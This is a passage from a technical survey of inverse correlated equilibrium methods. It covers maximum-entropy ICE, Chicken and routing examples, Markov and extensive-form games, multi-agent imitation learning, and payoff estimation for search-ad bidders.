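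Σ_f Regret(σ̃ | λ_f) + log Z(λ).

The first term adds up, over all deviations f, the largest regret in the record for players whose utility weights are λ_f. The second term contains

Z(λ) = Σₐ exp(−Σ_f ⟨r_f(a), λ_f⟩),

where r_f(a) is the change in features that deviation f would cause at outcome a. Once the best weights are known, the prediction is

σ̂(a) = exp(−Σ_f ⟨r_f(a), λ_f⟩) / Z(λ).

An outcome is therefore unlikely if players would gain by deviating from it, where the gain from each deviation is measured with that deviation's own weights. With known payoffs, every λ_f would be a non-negative multiple of the true weights. Here it can point in any direction, but the first term of the dual penalises weights under which the recorded players had a lot to gain by deviating. If the payoffs are known and the record is an equilibrium, this term is zero, leaving only log Z to minimise, as in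 the previous section.

The dual objective is also an upper bound on the prediction's log-loss if the actual behaviour has no more regret than the record, by the same calculation as with known payoffs. Minimising the dual therefore finds the lowest log-loss that a prediction of this form can guarantee.

### The gradient loop

The algorithm starts with every weight at zero, which makes all outcomes equally likely. It then repeats four steps.

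1. Compute the exponential for every outcome and divide by the total to get the current prediction.
2. For each deviation f, find the deviation g that would have been most profitable in the record for players with weights λ_f.
3. Take the regret features of g in the record and subtract those of f under the current prediction.
4. Lower the entries of λ_f where this difference is positive and raise them where it is negative, using smaller steps as the search goes on.

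Chicken with one feature, the true payoff, shows how the steps work together. When all four outcomes are equally likely, a driver would gain 2.25 on average by stopping on green, so the algorithm raises the weight on that deviation, which makes crashes less likely. Going on red would lose a driver 2.25, so a negative weight on that deviation would lower log Z at a rate of 2.25 per unit. But a negative weight describes drivers who enjoy crashing, and under the 60/40 light such a driver could have gained 6 by going on red. This gain counts against the negative weight and outweighs the reduction in log Z, so the weight on going on red stays at zero.

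The algorithm uses exponentiated gradient descent, which stores each weight as the difference of two positive numbers and updates both by multiplication. The number of steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. Waugh and colleagues state that the dual objective is within ε of its minimum after 2Δ² log(|Φ|K)/ε² steps, where Δ is the largest change in any feature that a deviation can cause, |Φ| is the number of deviations and K is the number of features. For the seven drivers, with Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,160 steps. Because the bound is conservative, in practice they prefer to measure the gap between the original and dual objectives at each step and stop when it is small enough.

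The sum over all outcomes in step 1 takes the most computation. In the seven-driver game, 21 deviations apply at each outcome, each with four features, so one pass takes about 1.4 million multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly. With twenty drivers there are more than a trillion outcomes, and the calculation becomes impractical unless the game has a suitable structure, such as a network close to a tree, as described earlier.

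Waugh and colleagues' 2010 algorithm also summed over all outcomes, but it had to solve linear programmes at every step, and its bound on the number of steps grew with the square of the number of features.

### One feature and two features in Chicken

When the true payoff is the only feature and the 60/40 light is the record, MaxEnt ICE predicts the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium of the previous section, with crashes in 3.3% of meetings. Because the record is an equilibrium, the prediction must be one too, and the polytope's other constraints are too loose to change it.

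The 2010 paper's figures for the same case, with crashes in 3.7% of meetings, slightly violate the equilibrium condition. The figures sum to one, so the cause is more likely a search that stopped early than a misprint.

With separate features for crashing and crossing alone, the polytope contains only traffic lights that favour neither driver by more than 60/40. The even light, under which each driver crosses half the time, has the highest entropy and is therefore the prediction. If the drivers keep following the 60/40 light, its log-loss is 1.00 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for the one-feature prediction, so the observer who knows less about the payoffs predicts better here.

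But the prediction would remain 50/50 even after a million observations, because the polytope allows an even split and maximum entropy always selects it. An observer with enough data would predict better using the recorded frequencies.

The two-feature prediction also runs into the problem with zero probabilities described in the previous section: the weights would have to grow without limit to rule out crashes completely. Waugh and colleagues give a version of the programme with slack, which lets every regret feature miss its target by up to ν and maximises

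H(σ̂) − Cν,

where C is a penalty that the observer chooses. In the dual, C caps the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. For Chicken with two features, the slack version gives crashes and joint stops a probability of 1/(2 + 2e^(C/2)) each, which shrinks quickly as C grows.

Waugh and colleagues recommend a C at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the true weights. For drivers with weights of −10 and 1, the minimum is 11, which gives a predicted crash rate of 0.2%. Weights of −1 and 0.1 describe the same drivers in different units, but the minimum is then 1.1, which gives a predicted crash rate of 18%. The observer cannot infer the scale of the payoffs from behaviour, and so cannot tell which minimum is right. If no bound is available, Waugh and colleagues suggest first solving the problem without slack and using the size of the resulting weights, but in this example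 those weights are infinite. A large C is the safer choice if the observer trusts the constraints.

### What the weights mean

The dual returns a weight vector for each deviation, and these vectors can differ, so they are not a single payoff function that explains what everyone did.

In the two-feature example with C = 11, one solution gives each driver's "stop on green" deviation the weights (−2.75, 0) and the "go on red" deviation the weights (0, 2.75). The first weights describe drivers who care only about avoiding crashes and would object if the prediction gained entropy from more crashes. The second describe drivers who care only about getting across and would object if it gained entropy from more joint stops. The actual drivers, with weights of −10 and 1, care about both.

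The 2011 paper nevertheless proposes a way to turn these vectors into a single estimate. It gives each deviation a share π_f, equal to its part of the cap C on the weights, and averages:

ŵ = Σ π_f λ_f.

In the example, every share is 1/4, so ŵ = (−1.375, 1.375). By this estimate, a crash is as bad as a crossing is good, but it is actually ten times as bad.

The average is also not unique. Suppose we move all the crash weight from driver 2's "stop on green" to driver 1's. The prediction does not change, because only the sum of the two weights affects the probability of a crash. The dual objective does not change either. But the estimate becomes (−2.75, 1.375), which makes a crash twice as bad as a crossing is good. The observer could get either estimate from the same record and prediction, depending on where the search stopped.

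No other way of averaging would have found the true ratio, because a record without crashes cannot show how much the drivers mind them. When the observer uses the true payoff as the only feature, only its sign is left to recover. Some records contain more information about payoffs, but MaxEnt ICE searches for weights that limit the entropy of the prediction, and these may differ from the players' own weights.

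The abstract of the 2011 paper describes a technique for predicting behaviour "as well as recovering a reward function". The abstract of the longer 2013 version no longer mentions recovering a reward function, only predicting and generalising behaviour.

### How many observations it needs

The method uses the observed behaviour only to estimate the average regret features. In the seven-driver game, it estimates 336 averages instead of 16,384 frequencies. Waugh and colleagues contrast this with econometric work on markets, which typically treats the observed behaviour as accurate and so does not suit small samples.

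The 2011 paper gives a bound on the number of independent observations, M. If

M ≥ (2/ε²) · log(2|Φ|K/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector w satisfies

Regret(σ̃ | w) ≤ Regret(σ | w) + εΔ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. It applies the inequality to each regret feature and adds up the probabilities of failure.

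For the seven drivers, with four features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,900 observations. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of outcomes, to 65,536, but raise the bound by fewer than 30 observations. With twenty drivers, the bound would be about 2,100. Data is therefore a much smaller obstacle than computation in games with many players.

The constant in the bound differs between the 2011 paper and the longer version. When feature changes can lie anywhere between −Δ and Δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives the 2011 constant of 2.

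The guarantee can be weak because the permitted error grows with the size of the weights. In Chicken with two features, ε = 0.1 requires about 1,150 meetings. For drivers with weights of −10 and 1, the regret could still be off by 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, which is more than the value of getting across. Reducing this to 0.11 would take a hundred times as many meetings. The bound also does not limit log-loss. The 50/50 prediction has no more regret than the 60/40 light under any weights, but it mispredicts how often each driver crosses.

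### Predicting play in a new game

Knowing what people want is most useful when their situation changes, because a table of past frequencies no longer applies. MaxEnt ICE can predict behaviour in a new game if its outcomes have the same features as those of the old one. The observer compares the regret features predicted in the new game with those recorded in the old one.

This requires an assumption that links the two games. Waugh and colleagues call it transfer rationality: for some constant κ and every weight vector, the regret of the players' behaviour in the new game is at most κ times their regret in the old one. People who do well in one game plausibly also do well in a similar one, but requiring the bound to hold for every weight vector is a stronger assumption.

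Suppose the city replaces the crossing in Chicken with a bridge, so that both drivers can cross at once without crashing. Drivers who like getting across should now always go, but the observer has not ruled out drivers who dislike it. Under the 60/40 light, such a driver could have gained at most 0.6 by stopping on green. If both drivers always go at the bridge, the same driver could gain 1 by stopping. With κ = 1, the prediction that both always go therefore violates the constraints, and no other prediction satisfies all of them.

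This is the main reason the programme has a slack variable, which guarantees that a prediction exists. With a large penalty C, the programme's best compromise is to predict that each driver at the bridge stops 20% of the time, which no real driver would have a reason to do. If the observer sets κ to 5/3, or rules out drivers who dislike getting across, the method predicts that both drivers always go. Waugh and colleagues treat κ as part of the scale of the regrets and do not say how to choose it, though in this example the prediction depends on it.

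### The routing tests

In the seven-driver game, some road segments are more prone to congestion and accidents than others. Each driver records four features on arriving home: travel time, distance, fuel used, and time spent stopped at intersections or in traffic jams. The drivers care mainly about saving time and slightly about fuel. Waugh and colleagues computed an approximate correlated equilibrium that maximises the drivers' total payoff, sampled outcomes from it, and measured how well several methods predicted the full distribution.

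They compared MaxEnt ICE with three alternatives:

- a table of recorded frequencies, combined with a uniform prior so that unseen outcomes keep some probability
- a logistic model, in which the probability of an outcome depends on its features but not on what the drivers could gain by deviating
- maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, a method for single agents, fitted to each driver separately

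MaxEnt ICE was the most accurate when observations were scarce, and it came close to its best performance after only 16 observations. At that point, at least 16,368 of the 16,384 outcomes had never been observed, so a table of frequencies could not tell them apart. The table became more accurate than MaxEnt ICE only after about 10,000 observations. The theoretical bound requires about 1,900 observations at ε = 0.1, far more than 16.

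Waugh and colleagues next tested transfer to four modified games. They compared MaxEnt ICE only with the logistic model, because the frequency table generally cannot be used for transfer.

| Change to the game | Log-loss of the logistic model | Log-loss of MaxEnt ICE |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway adds a fifth route | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver joins | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Drivers care more about fuel | 3.498 | 3.137 |
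| Roadworks delay traffic on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The true behaviour has a log-loss of about 2.7 in these games, the lowest that any method could reach. MaxEnt ICE exceeded this minimum by roughly a quarter to three-fifths as much as the logistic model did. Its advantage was largest for the new highway, which gives drivers an option they didn't have in the original game.

The absolute log-losses are harder to interpret. Waugh and colleagues report that treating all outcomes as equally likely gives a log-loss of about 6.8 in all four games. With 16,384 outcomes, it should be 14 bits, or 9.7 with natural logarithms, and it should rise when a driver or route is added. The rankings still hold if the same unexplained scale applies to every method.

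The fuel test also fits the theory less well than the others. Transfer assumes that the drivers' weights stay the same while the game changes, but here the researchers changed the weights. A real fuel shortage could change the features instead, for example if the fuel feature measured what drivers paid and the price went up.

The larger limitation is that the data satisfied the method's assumptions by design. The drivers were in an approximate correlated equilibrium, and their payoffs were a weighted sum of features available to the method. The tests show that MaxEnt ICE uses small samples well under these conditions, even with so many outcomes, but they provide no evidence that actual drivers behave this way. None of the alternative methods assumed a Nash or quantal response equilibrium, so the tests also cannot show whether correlated equilibrium was a better starting point than other theories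 of strategic behaviour.

The researchers also knew the drivers' true weights, so they could have checked how close the averaged estimate ŵ came to them. They reported only log-loss, which measures predictive accuracy. As the Chicken example shows, a method can predict well and still estimate the payoffs badly.

### Human players and hotel chains

The longer version of the paper adds two datasets that did not come from a computed equilibrium. One has 30,000 observations of people playing a market entry game, in which four players each decide whether to enter a market that becomes less profitable as more of them enter. The best choice therefore depends on what the others do, as in Chicken.

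Market entry is a more serious test than the routing game because people need not play an equilibrium. But it does not test the method where its advantage is greatest, because four players with two actions each have only 16 possible outcomes. The full dataset averages almost 1,900 observations per outcome, so simple frequencies are a strong competitor. The same people also played repeatedly, which violates the sample bound's assumption that observations are independent. Although the experimenters set the payoffs, the paper scores its predictions by log-loss, which again does not test whether the weights match those payoffs.

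The other dataset covers hotel chains in Texas and has 2,205 observations. The game changes between observations because local markets differ in ways that affect how profitable a hotel would be. A baseline without features has to make the same prediction for every market. The reported gains over this baseline are 2.6%, 4.3% and 6.3%.

These gains are modest, and comparison with a featureless baseline cannot show whether they come from the features or from assuming low regret. Any reasonable model with information about a local market should beat one with none, whether or not it includes game theory.

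The hotel model was also simpler than the method described above. It used regret matching, the strictest version of the constraints, but with shared weights instead of a separate vector for every deviation by every chain. Sharing weights loosens the constraints because the fitted prediction matches only the sum of the regret features for deviations that share a vector, so one deviation can become more profitable if another becomes less so. The prediction therefore need not be strongly rational, and it loses the guarantee that no player has more to gain than before. The hotel results support this simpler model but provide little evidence about the full ICE polytope.

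Nobody knows the hotel chains' true payoffs, so this test could not have checked the weights even in principle.

### Later uses and comparisons

Researchers still cite MaxEnt ICE, but mostly as background to other methods. No independent replication of its experiments seems to have appeared by 2026. The method's most direct influence has been on imitation learning, through the regret gap that Tang and colleagues took from it.

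Several later papers describe the 2011 method mainly as a way to infer payoffs. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes it in a table of methods for learning utility functions, where it is listed as applying to normal-form games and assuming correlated equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) says it recovers a polytope of compatible payoff functions, but the polytope in the 2011 paper consists of joint distributions. Goktas and colleagues write that the method is meant to reproduce the observed behaviour through a maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. That description is accurate in Chicken with one feature but not with two.

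The other method called inverse correlated equilibrium does infer payoffs. It is the linear programme that Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues set out in *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings* (2013).

Unlike MaxEnt ICE, that method has been tested on how well it recovers known payoff weights. Besides the games of Chicken described earlier, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues simulated two cars approaching an intersection without traffic lights. The payoffs depended on features such as each car's time to the intersection and the risk of a near-collision. The researchers chose the true weights, sampled behaviour from the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium, and compared the inferred weights with the true ones. The linear programme's average error was 0.111 with both 500 and 2,000 observations, so sampling error was not the main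 cause. Their own maximum-likelihood method had an error of 0.017 with 2,000 observations. In another simulation, where the cars obeyed private signals, the linear programme's predictions were correct 41.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the maximum-likelihood method.

Like the routing tests, most of these simulations were weak tests because their data came from the kind of equilibrium that the methods assumed. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also ran a simulation without signals, in which each car acted independently. Neither correlated equilibrium method fitted this behaviour well, so the researchers used a model in which each driver responds, with some randomness, to the other's last action. It predicted 72.6% of the actions correctly.

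## Games played over many steps

MaxEnt ICE treats each meeting at a crossing as a separate choice. In many interactions, though, what agents do now changes the situation they face later. The standard model for this is a Markov game. In each state, the players act at the same time, receive payoffs, and move to the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and all the players' actions. Each player cares about the total payoff over time, often with later payoffs discounted by a factor γ per step.

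### Products of unknowns

Suppose the two drivers from the original game of Chicken meet in the morning and again in the evening, and a morning crash keeps both cars off the road for the rest of the day. Let v be driver 1's average payoff in the evening if there is no crash. If driver 1 stops on green while driver 2 is coming, he now avoids the crash and also keeps his evening. The morning condition for obeying a green light becomes

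(10 + v) · GG − GS ≤ 0,

where GG and GS are the morning probabilities of a crash and of driver 1 crossing alone. But v depends on the evening's probabilities, which are also unknown, so the condition multiplies one unknown by another. Ziebart and colleagues identify this as the first obstacle to extending maximum-entropy equilibrium to Markov games.

The equilibria then need not form a convex set. In one equilibrium, driver 2 always crosses in the morning and driver 1 always crosses in the evening. In another, driver 2 always crosses in the evening, and out of every 22 mornings, the drivers crash in one, driver 1 crosses alone in 10 and driver 2 crosses alone in 11. Driver 1 accepts the risk of a crash in the second equilibrium because he has nothing to lose in the evening. If we average the two morning distributions, and separately the two evening ones, some of the risk remains, but driver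 1 now has an evening worth 0.5 to lose. He would gain 1/88 on average by stopping on green, so the averaged distributions are not an equilibrium.

The problem becomes linear again if the unknowns are the probabilities of whole days. The drivers could toss a coin each day to choose one of the two equilibria for both meetings, and the result would be another equilibrium, for the same reason that pooling records of equilibria gives an equilibrium. Ziebart and colleagues prove a general version, with one variable for each pair of a joint-action sequence and a state sequence. Linear constraints prevent actions from depending on states that have not yet occurred. With three players, two actions each, two states and ten steps, this takes more than a trillion variables.

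They also claim in their theorem that linear constraints can force play to depend only on the current state and the time. The proof does not establish this, and the coin toss is a counterexample. Both original equilibria have this property, but their mixture does not, because in the mixture what happened in the morning carries information about the evening.

### Causal entropy

The second obstacle is that a sequence of states and actions has several entropies. Ziebart and colleagues use causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty about each joint action given everything that has happened so far:

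H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, s₁, …, sₜ).

The joint entropy of actions and states also counts uncertainty about the states, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable consequences. The ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given all the states is also flawed, because it conditions on future states, which often reveal what the players did.

Suppose a driver is indifferent between three roads home. Roads 1 and 2 end at the same car park, while road 3 ends in one of eight streets with equal probability. Maximising each kind of entropy gives a different prediction.

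| Entropy maximised | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Joint | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Conditional on all states | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Maximizing joint entropy favours road 3 because its destination adds three bits of uncertainty, although that uncertainty has nothing to do with the driver's choice. Maximizing conditional entropy gives road 3 zero probability because a car that ends up in any of the eight streets must have taken that road. The conditional-entropy model's log-loss therefore becomes infinite the first time the driver takes road 3.

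### The equilibrium and the backward algorithm

The maximum causal entropy correlated equilibrium is the one with the highest causal entropy among those in which no player gains by replacing an action at any step. This must hold in every state, including those that play never reaches, and the remaining play from each state must also have the highest causal entropy. The solution resembles the one-shot formula:

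π(a | s) ∝ exp(−Σ λᵢ(s, aᵢ, y) · gᵢ(y, a, s) + E(a, s)).

Here gᵢ is player i's total gain, now and later, from playing y instead of aᵢ. The multipliers λ are again non-negative and can differ between time steps. The new term, E(a, s), is the expected causal entropy of later play. It makes a joint action more likely if that action leads to less predictable behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues compute the equilibrium backwards, much as planners solve single-agent problems.

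1. For each state at the last step, find the one-shot correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy.
2. Calculate each player's expected payoff and the expected entropy from that step on.
3. Go back one step and treat these values as fixed. The equilibrium conditions are then linear in the current probabilities, so finding the highest-entropy solution is a convex problem.
4. Repeat until the first step.

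The trillion-variable problem becomes 20 small problems with eight probabilities each.

In the two-meeting version of Chicken, evening play is the same as in the one-shot game and gives each driver an expected payoff of zero, so their morning incentives are unchanged. But a morning crash would remove the evening's 1.74 bits of entropy, so the predicted morning crash rate falls from 3.34% to 3.28%, and the share of mornings when both stop rises from 29.9% to 31.1%.

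Fixing later play first makes the calculation feasible, but it can break Ziebart and colleagues' stated guarantee that their equilibrium minimises the worst-case log-loss over all correlated equilibria. Suppose driver 1 can either go to the crossing from the milder game of Chicken or take a detour worth 2.1 to him. The highest-entropy equilibrium at the crossing makes all four outcomes equally likely and gives him an average utility of 2, so the algorithm predicts that he will always take the detour. If a traffic light always gives him priority at the crossing, he gets 4 there and never takes the detour. This is also an equilibrium, but the algorithm gave zero probability to his going to the crossing.

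### The test on random games

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on random Markov games with two states, two actions per player, ten steps and a discount factor of 0.75. They generated 100 games with three players and 100 with four. For each game they computed seven equilibria, each with a different selection rule, and measured how well each one predicted the first joint action under the other six.

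Many of the equilibria gave some joint actions zero probability, which would have made the usual log-loss infinite. The researchers therefore calculated log-loss only for actions with nonzero predicted probability, and separately reported how often players took the others.

| Selection rule | Log-loss, 3 players | Ruled out, 3 players | Log-loss, 4 players | Ruled out, 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
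| Highest causal entropy | 1.97 bits | 0.0% | 3.48 bits | 0.0% |
| Highest total payoff | 2.58 | 14.7% | 5.64 | 17.6% |
| Best for player 1 | 2.54 | 12.4% | 5.42 | 14.8% |
| Best for player 2 | 2.83 | 11.2% | 5.93 | 16.6% |
| Worst for player 1 | 2.63 | 0.0% | 4.34 | 0.0% |
| Worst for player 2 | 2.52 | 0.1% | 4.18 | 0.0% |
| Largest lead of player 1 over player 2 | 2.66 | 3.2% | 5.36 | 6.9% |

Treating all joint actions as equally likely, which requires no knowledge of the game, would give a log-loss of 3 bits with three players and 4 bits with four. With four players, only causal entropy did better than this. Other rules sometimes did better than causal entropy when the players' aims were similar to those built into the rule. For instance, the rule that maximises player 1's lead over player 2 had a log-loss of 1.90 bits when predicting player 1's best equilibrium, compared with 1.95 for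 causal entropy.

The averages slightly favour causal entropy, because its play is very random and only the other rules were tested on predicting it. Causal entropy still ranks first when those cases are left out. A more serious limitation is that all the behaviour came from exact equilibria of games whose payoffs the forecaster knew. Ziebart and colleagues leave unknown payoffs to future work, so they did not produce a multi-step version of MaxEnt ICE.

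### Hidden information

In a Markov game, every player sees the current state. Extensive-form games do not require this. They represent play as a tree and group the points that a player cannot tell apart into information sets. A poker player, for example, knows the bets but not the other players' cards. A complete plan specifies an action for every information set, so the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

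In games played over many steps, the set of correlated equilibria depends on when a mediator gives recommendations. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, each player receives a complete plan before play begins. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, players receive each recommendation only when they reach the information set where it applies, and they receive no more after they deviate.

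The difference can be large. *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games* (Dudík and Gordon, 2009) gives an example in which a student decides whether to study and then answers "yes" or "no" to a question at a job interview. The employer hears only the answer before deciding whether to hire. The student's payoff is listed first.

| | Hired | Not hired |
|---|---|---|
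| Student studies | 4, 5 | −1, 0 |
| Student does not study | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator picks one of the two answers at random, tells it to the student only after he has studied, and advises the employer to hire only on that answer. The student gets 4 if he studies and averages 2.5 if he doesn't, because he has to guess, so studying is better. If he received the whole plan in advance, he would know the answer without studying and get 5. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium he therefore never studies, and the employer never hires him.

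Dudík and Gordon's algorithm searches for the extensive-form correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. It samples plans from the current distribution, finds the deviation that would gain a player most on those samples, and lowers the probability of plans where that deviation would help the player. It stops when no deviation gains more than a chosen tolerance. Dudík and Gordon prove that it converges to an approximate equilibrium, and they test it on three-player poker with eight cards and on networks of up to 400 players.

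The tolerance ε limits the gain only from deviations that begin at one particular recommendation. A player who deviates at many different recommendations could gain more, up to 1,344ε in the poker game according to the general bound. The user can also require the equilibrium to be consistent with observed behaviour, which brings the method closer to the inverse problem, but the method still requires known payoffs.

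Normal-form correlated equilibria of these games seem harder to compute. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding one is in PPAD for any number of players, provided players never forget what they knew or did. The problem is therefore no harder than computing a Nash equilibrium from a two-player payoff table. For two-player game trees, this already followed from earlier work, because finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. With more players, an exact Nash equilibrium can require irrational probabilities, so a new proof was needed.

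The proof starts from a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium. It then selects at most 1 + N(N − 1) combinations of plans, where N is the number of end points in the tree, while preserving what every player would gain from every deviation. On any set this small, the lowest achievable regret is either zero or above a known threshold. The approximate equilibrium's regret is below that threshold, so an exact equilibrium must exist on the same combinations, and a linear programme finds it.

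Cheval and colleagues also prove that the two-player problem is PPAD-hard if the equilibrium may use only a specified number of plan combinations, roughly quadratic in the size of the tree. They leave open whether the problem is hard without this limit, so an efficient algorithm may still exist. Their paper is still a draft, and they disclose using an AI model, GPT Astra 6.2, to explore and derive the results, so the proofs need independent checking.

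For comparison, they cite a 2008 algorithm by Huang and von Stengel that finds an extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. They also cite a recent proof that deciding whether any normal-form correlated equilibrium has a total payoff above a given value is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

### Why copying behaviour does not copy incentives

An observer who does not know the payoffs has another problem in games with several steps. In a one-shot game, the regret of a deviation depends on the other players' recorded actions. Over several steps, it also depends on how they would have reacted to the deviation, which the observer may never have seen.

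Tang and colleagues study a learner that replaces an expert who recommends actions to a group, as a new version of a navigation app might replace an old one. They compare the regret gap with the value gap, which is the most any agent would lose if everyone obeyed the learner instead of the expert. For a single agent the two gaps are equal, because the best achievable payoff is the same in both cases and cancels out. With several agents, the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is almost as large as possible.

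Their example is a game of H steps in which two agents share the same reward. The expert tells both to play action 1 at the start, and the path that follows gives no reward. If agent 1 plays action 2 instead, the game moves to a state that obedient agents never visit. The expert would tell both agents to play action 3 there, so agent 1 would gain nothing by deviating. A learner that has copied all the recorded behaviour may tell both to play action 1 in that state. Agent 1 can then play action 2 again and reach a path that gives a reward of 1 at almost every step. The expert's regret is 0 and the learner's is H − 2, even though they already behave identically in the states that obedient agents visit, so more recordings of the expert would not help.

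This also limits any extension of the ICE polytope to such games, because regret features cannot be computed from a record when the deviation leads to unvisited states.

Tang and colleagues consider two ways round the problem. The first is to assume that the expert visits every state with at least some probability β. Copying the expert with an average error of ε then leaves a regret gap of at most order εuH/β, where u limits the damage one deviation can do. But β can shrink exponentially as the game gets longer. Their MALICE algorithm removes the factor 1/β by giving more weight to states that a deviating agent would visit often. The second, used by their BLADES algorithm, is to ask the expert what it would recommend in the states that deviations lead to. They ran no experiments. Both algorithms loop over every possible deviation, and each agent has about 206 trillion of them in a game with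 ten states and three actions.

### Closing the gap

Later work has mostly aimed at Nash equilibrium, learning strategies without inferring payoffs. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) focus on two-player zero-sum Markov games. They measure how much more often a player's best response would visit a state than the recorded equilibrium does. If this ratio is bounded, copying the recorded actions works, and the data needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the most the players could gain in total by deviating.

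If the ratio is infinite, no method that uses only recordings can succeed in every game. Freihaut and colleagues prove that a gap of at least 1/(1 − γ) can remain even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the state. An equilibrium only has to deter deviations by one player at a time, so the expert may never visit states that matter once the learner makes a mistake and the opponent exploits it.

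Querying the expert removes this barrier. The MAIL-BRO algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε⁴, plus a separate procedure that computes best responses. MURMAIL avoids that procedure by looking for states where the learner is most uncertain about the expert, but its query bound is proportional to both 1/ε⁸ and 1/(1 − γ)¹². These two factors alone multiply to 10²⁰ when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. In experiments on the game from the proof, MURMAIL succeeded and copying failed when the ratio was infinite, but copying could be more efficient when the ratio was finite. According to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), a later algorithm, MAIL-WARM, needs only on the order of 1/ε² queries, which is the best possible rate.

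*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that recordings of the expert are enough if the expert visits every state and the learner exactly matches how often each action occurs in each state. The learner must then have the same strategy as the expert, so it is also in equilibrium. Matching only how often each state occurs does not guarantee this. In a three-state example where the learner does so, a player can still gain at least 5/3 · 1/(1 − γ) by deviating, and the maximum possible gain in any game is 2/(1 − γ).

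Recordings are also enough if the expert's strategies are dominant, meaning that each player's strategy is best whatever the others do. Bergerault and colleagues show that with n players and a copying error of ε, a player can then gain at most on the order of nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating. A deviation may still lead to states where the learner would react differently from the expert, but the deviating player cannot exploit this, because the expert's strategy is also the best reply to the learner's reactions.

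## Inferring sets of payoffs without maximum entropy

MaxEnt ICE predicts behaviour, and the weights it finds need not be the players' own. An observer who mainly wants to know the payoffs can instead report all payoffs under which the recorded play has low regret. This requires no rule for choosing among them, and the constraints are still linear.

### Payoffs and regret together

Real records rarely satisfy the equilibrium conditions exactly, so the observer lets each deviation gain up to some amount ε. A pair (w, ε) is consistent with the record σ̃ if

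⟨r_f(σ̃), w⟩ ≤ ε for every f in Φ.

The record fixes the regret features, so each inequality is linear in w and ε together, and the set of consistent pairs (w, ε) is convex. For a given ε, two linear programmes find the smallest and largest possible values of any one weight.

The allowance ε is meaningful only if the observer fixes the unit of payoff. Doubling both the weights and ε preserves consistency, so if the scale were free, any weights could be made consistent with a given positive ε by scaling them down.

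Take the two drivers whose recorded rates of going straight were 10% and 8%, and whose play no weights except zero could explain exactly. Set the weight on getting across alone to 1 and let a crash be k times as bad. The drivers then crash in 0.8% of meetings, and two of the four conditions decide the matter:

- driver 2 stops on green: 0.008k − 0.072 ≤ ε
- driver 1 goes on red: 0.828 − 0.072k ≤ ε

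With ε = 0, k would have to be at most 9 and at least 11.5. Allowing some regret opens up a range.

| Regret allowed (ε) | Possible values of k |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.018 | None |
| 0.018 | 11.25 |
| 0.05 | 10.8 to 15.3 |
| 0.10 | 10.1 to 21.5 |
| 0.20 | 8.7 to 34.0 |

The range grows mostly upwards because crashes are rare in the record, so making them worse adds little to what a driver would gain by stopping on green. If the drivers were playing the mixed equilibrium of the original game, the true k is 10, which enters the set only when ε reaches 0.108, six times the smallest workable value. An observer who keeps ε as low as possible can therefore exclude the true k because of a small sampling error.

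### Two early estimators

Yang (2006), in *Correlated Equilibrium and the Estimation of Static Discrete Games with Complete Information*, wanted to estimate firms' payoffs without knowing which of several Nash equilibria they were playing. The set of correlated equilibria includes all the Nash equilibria, so an observer can work with that set instead. Yang's method first estimates how often each outcome occurs, then looks for the payoff parameters that minimise the average distance between these frequencies and the set of correlated equilibria. A series of linear programmes gives bounds on the parameters. The tolerance for error here is a distance between distributions, whereas ε measures what a player could gain.

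Ratliff and colleagues designed the linear programme mentioned earlier for people who must trade off competing aims. It gives each player a separate set of utility parameters. They applied it first to a simulated game of Chicken, then to a trial of a mobile fitness game in which five players could earn rewards for burning calories but gave up some privacy to do so. The parameters were meant to show how much each player cared about privacy compared with the other aims. Nobody knew the players' actual preferences, so the trial illustrated the method without testing whether its estimates were accurate.

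### Bidders for search advertising

Search engines run an auction for each search to decide which advertisements appear and in what order. In the common format, the generalised second-price (GSP) auction, advertisers bid an amount per click, and the platform ranks them by their bids, adjusted by a score for each advertiser. Each advertiser pays, per click, the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The platform sees every bid but does not know how much a click is worth to each advertiser.

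Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer these values without assuming that the bidders have reached an equilibrium. They assume that an advertiser's value per click, v, is constant throughout the record, and that the advertiser did at most ε worse on average than the best fixed bid in hindsight. The second assumption limits only external regret, so it holds with ε = 0 in every coarse correlated equilibrium. It also covers bidders whose bids never converge, as long as they learn reasonably well.

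For any alternative bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the number of extra clicks the advertiser would have received by bidding b′ every time, and ΔC(b′) the extra cost. Both can be negative. The assumption then becomes

v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

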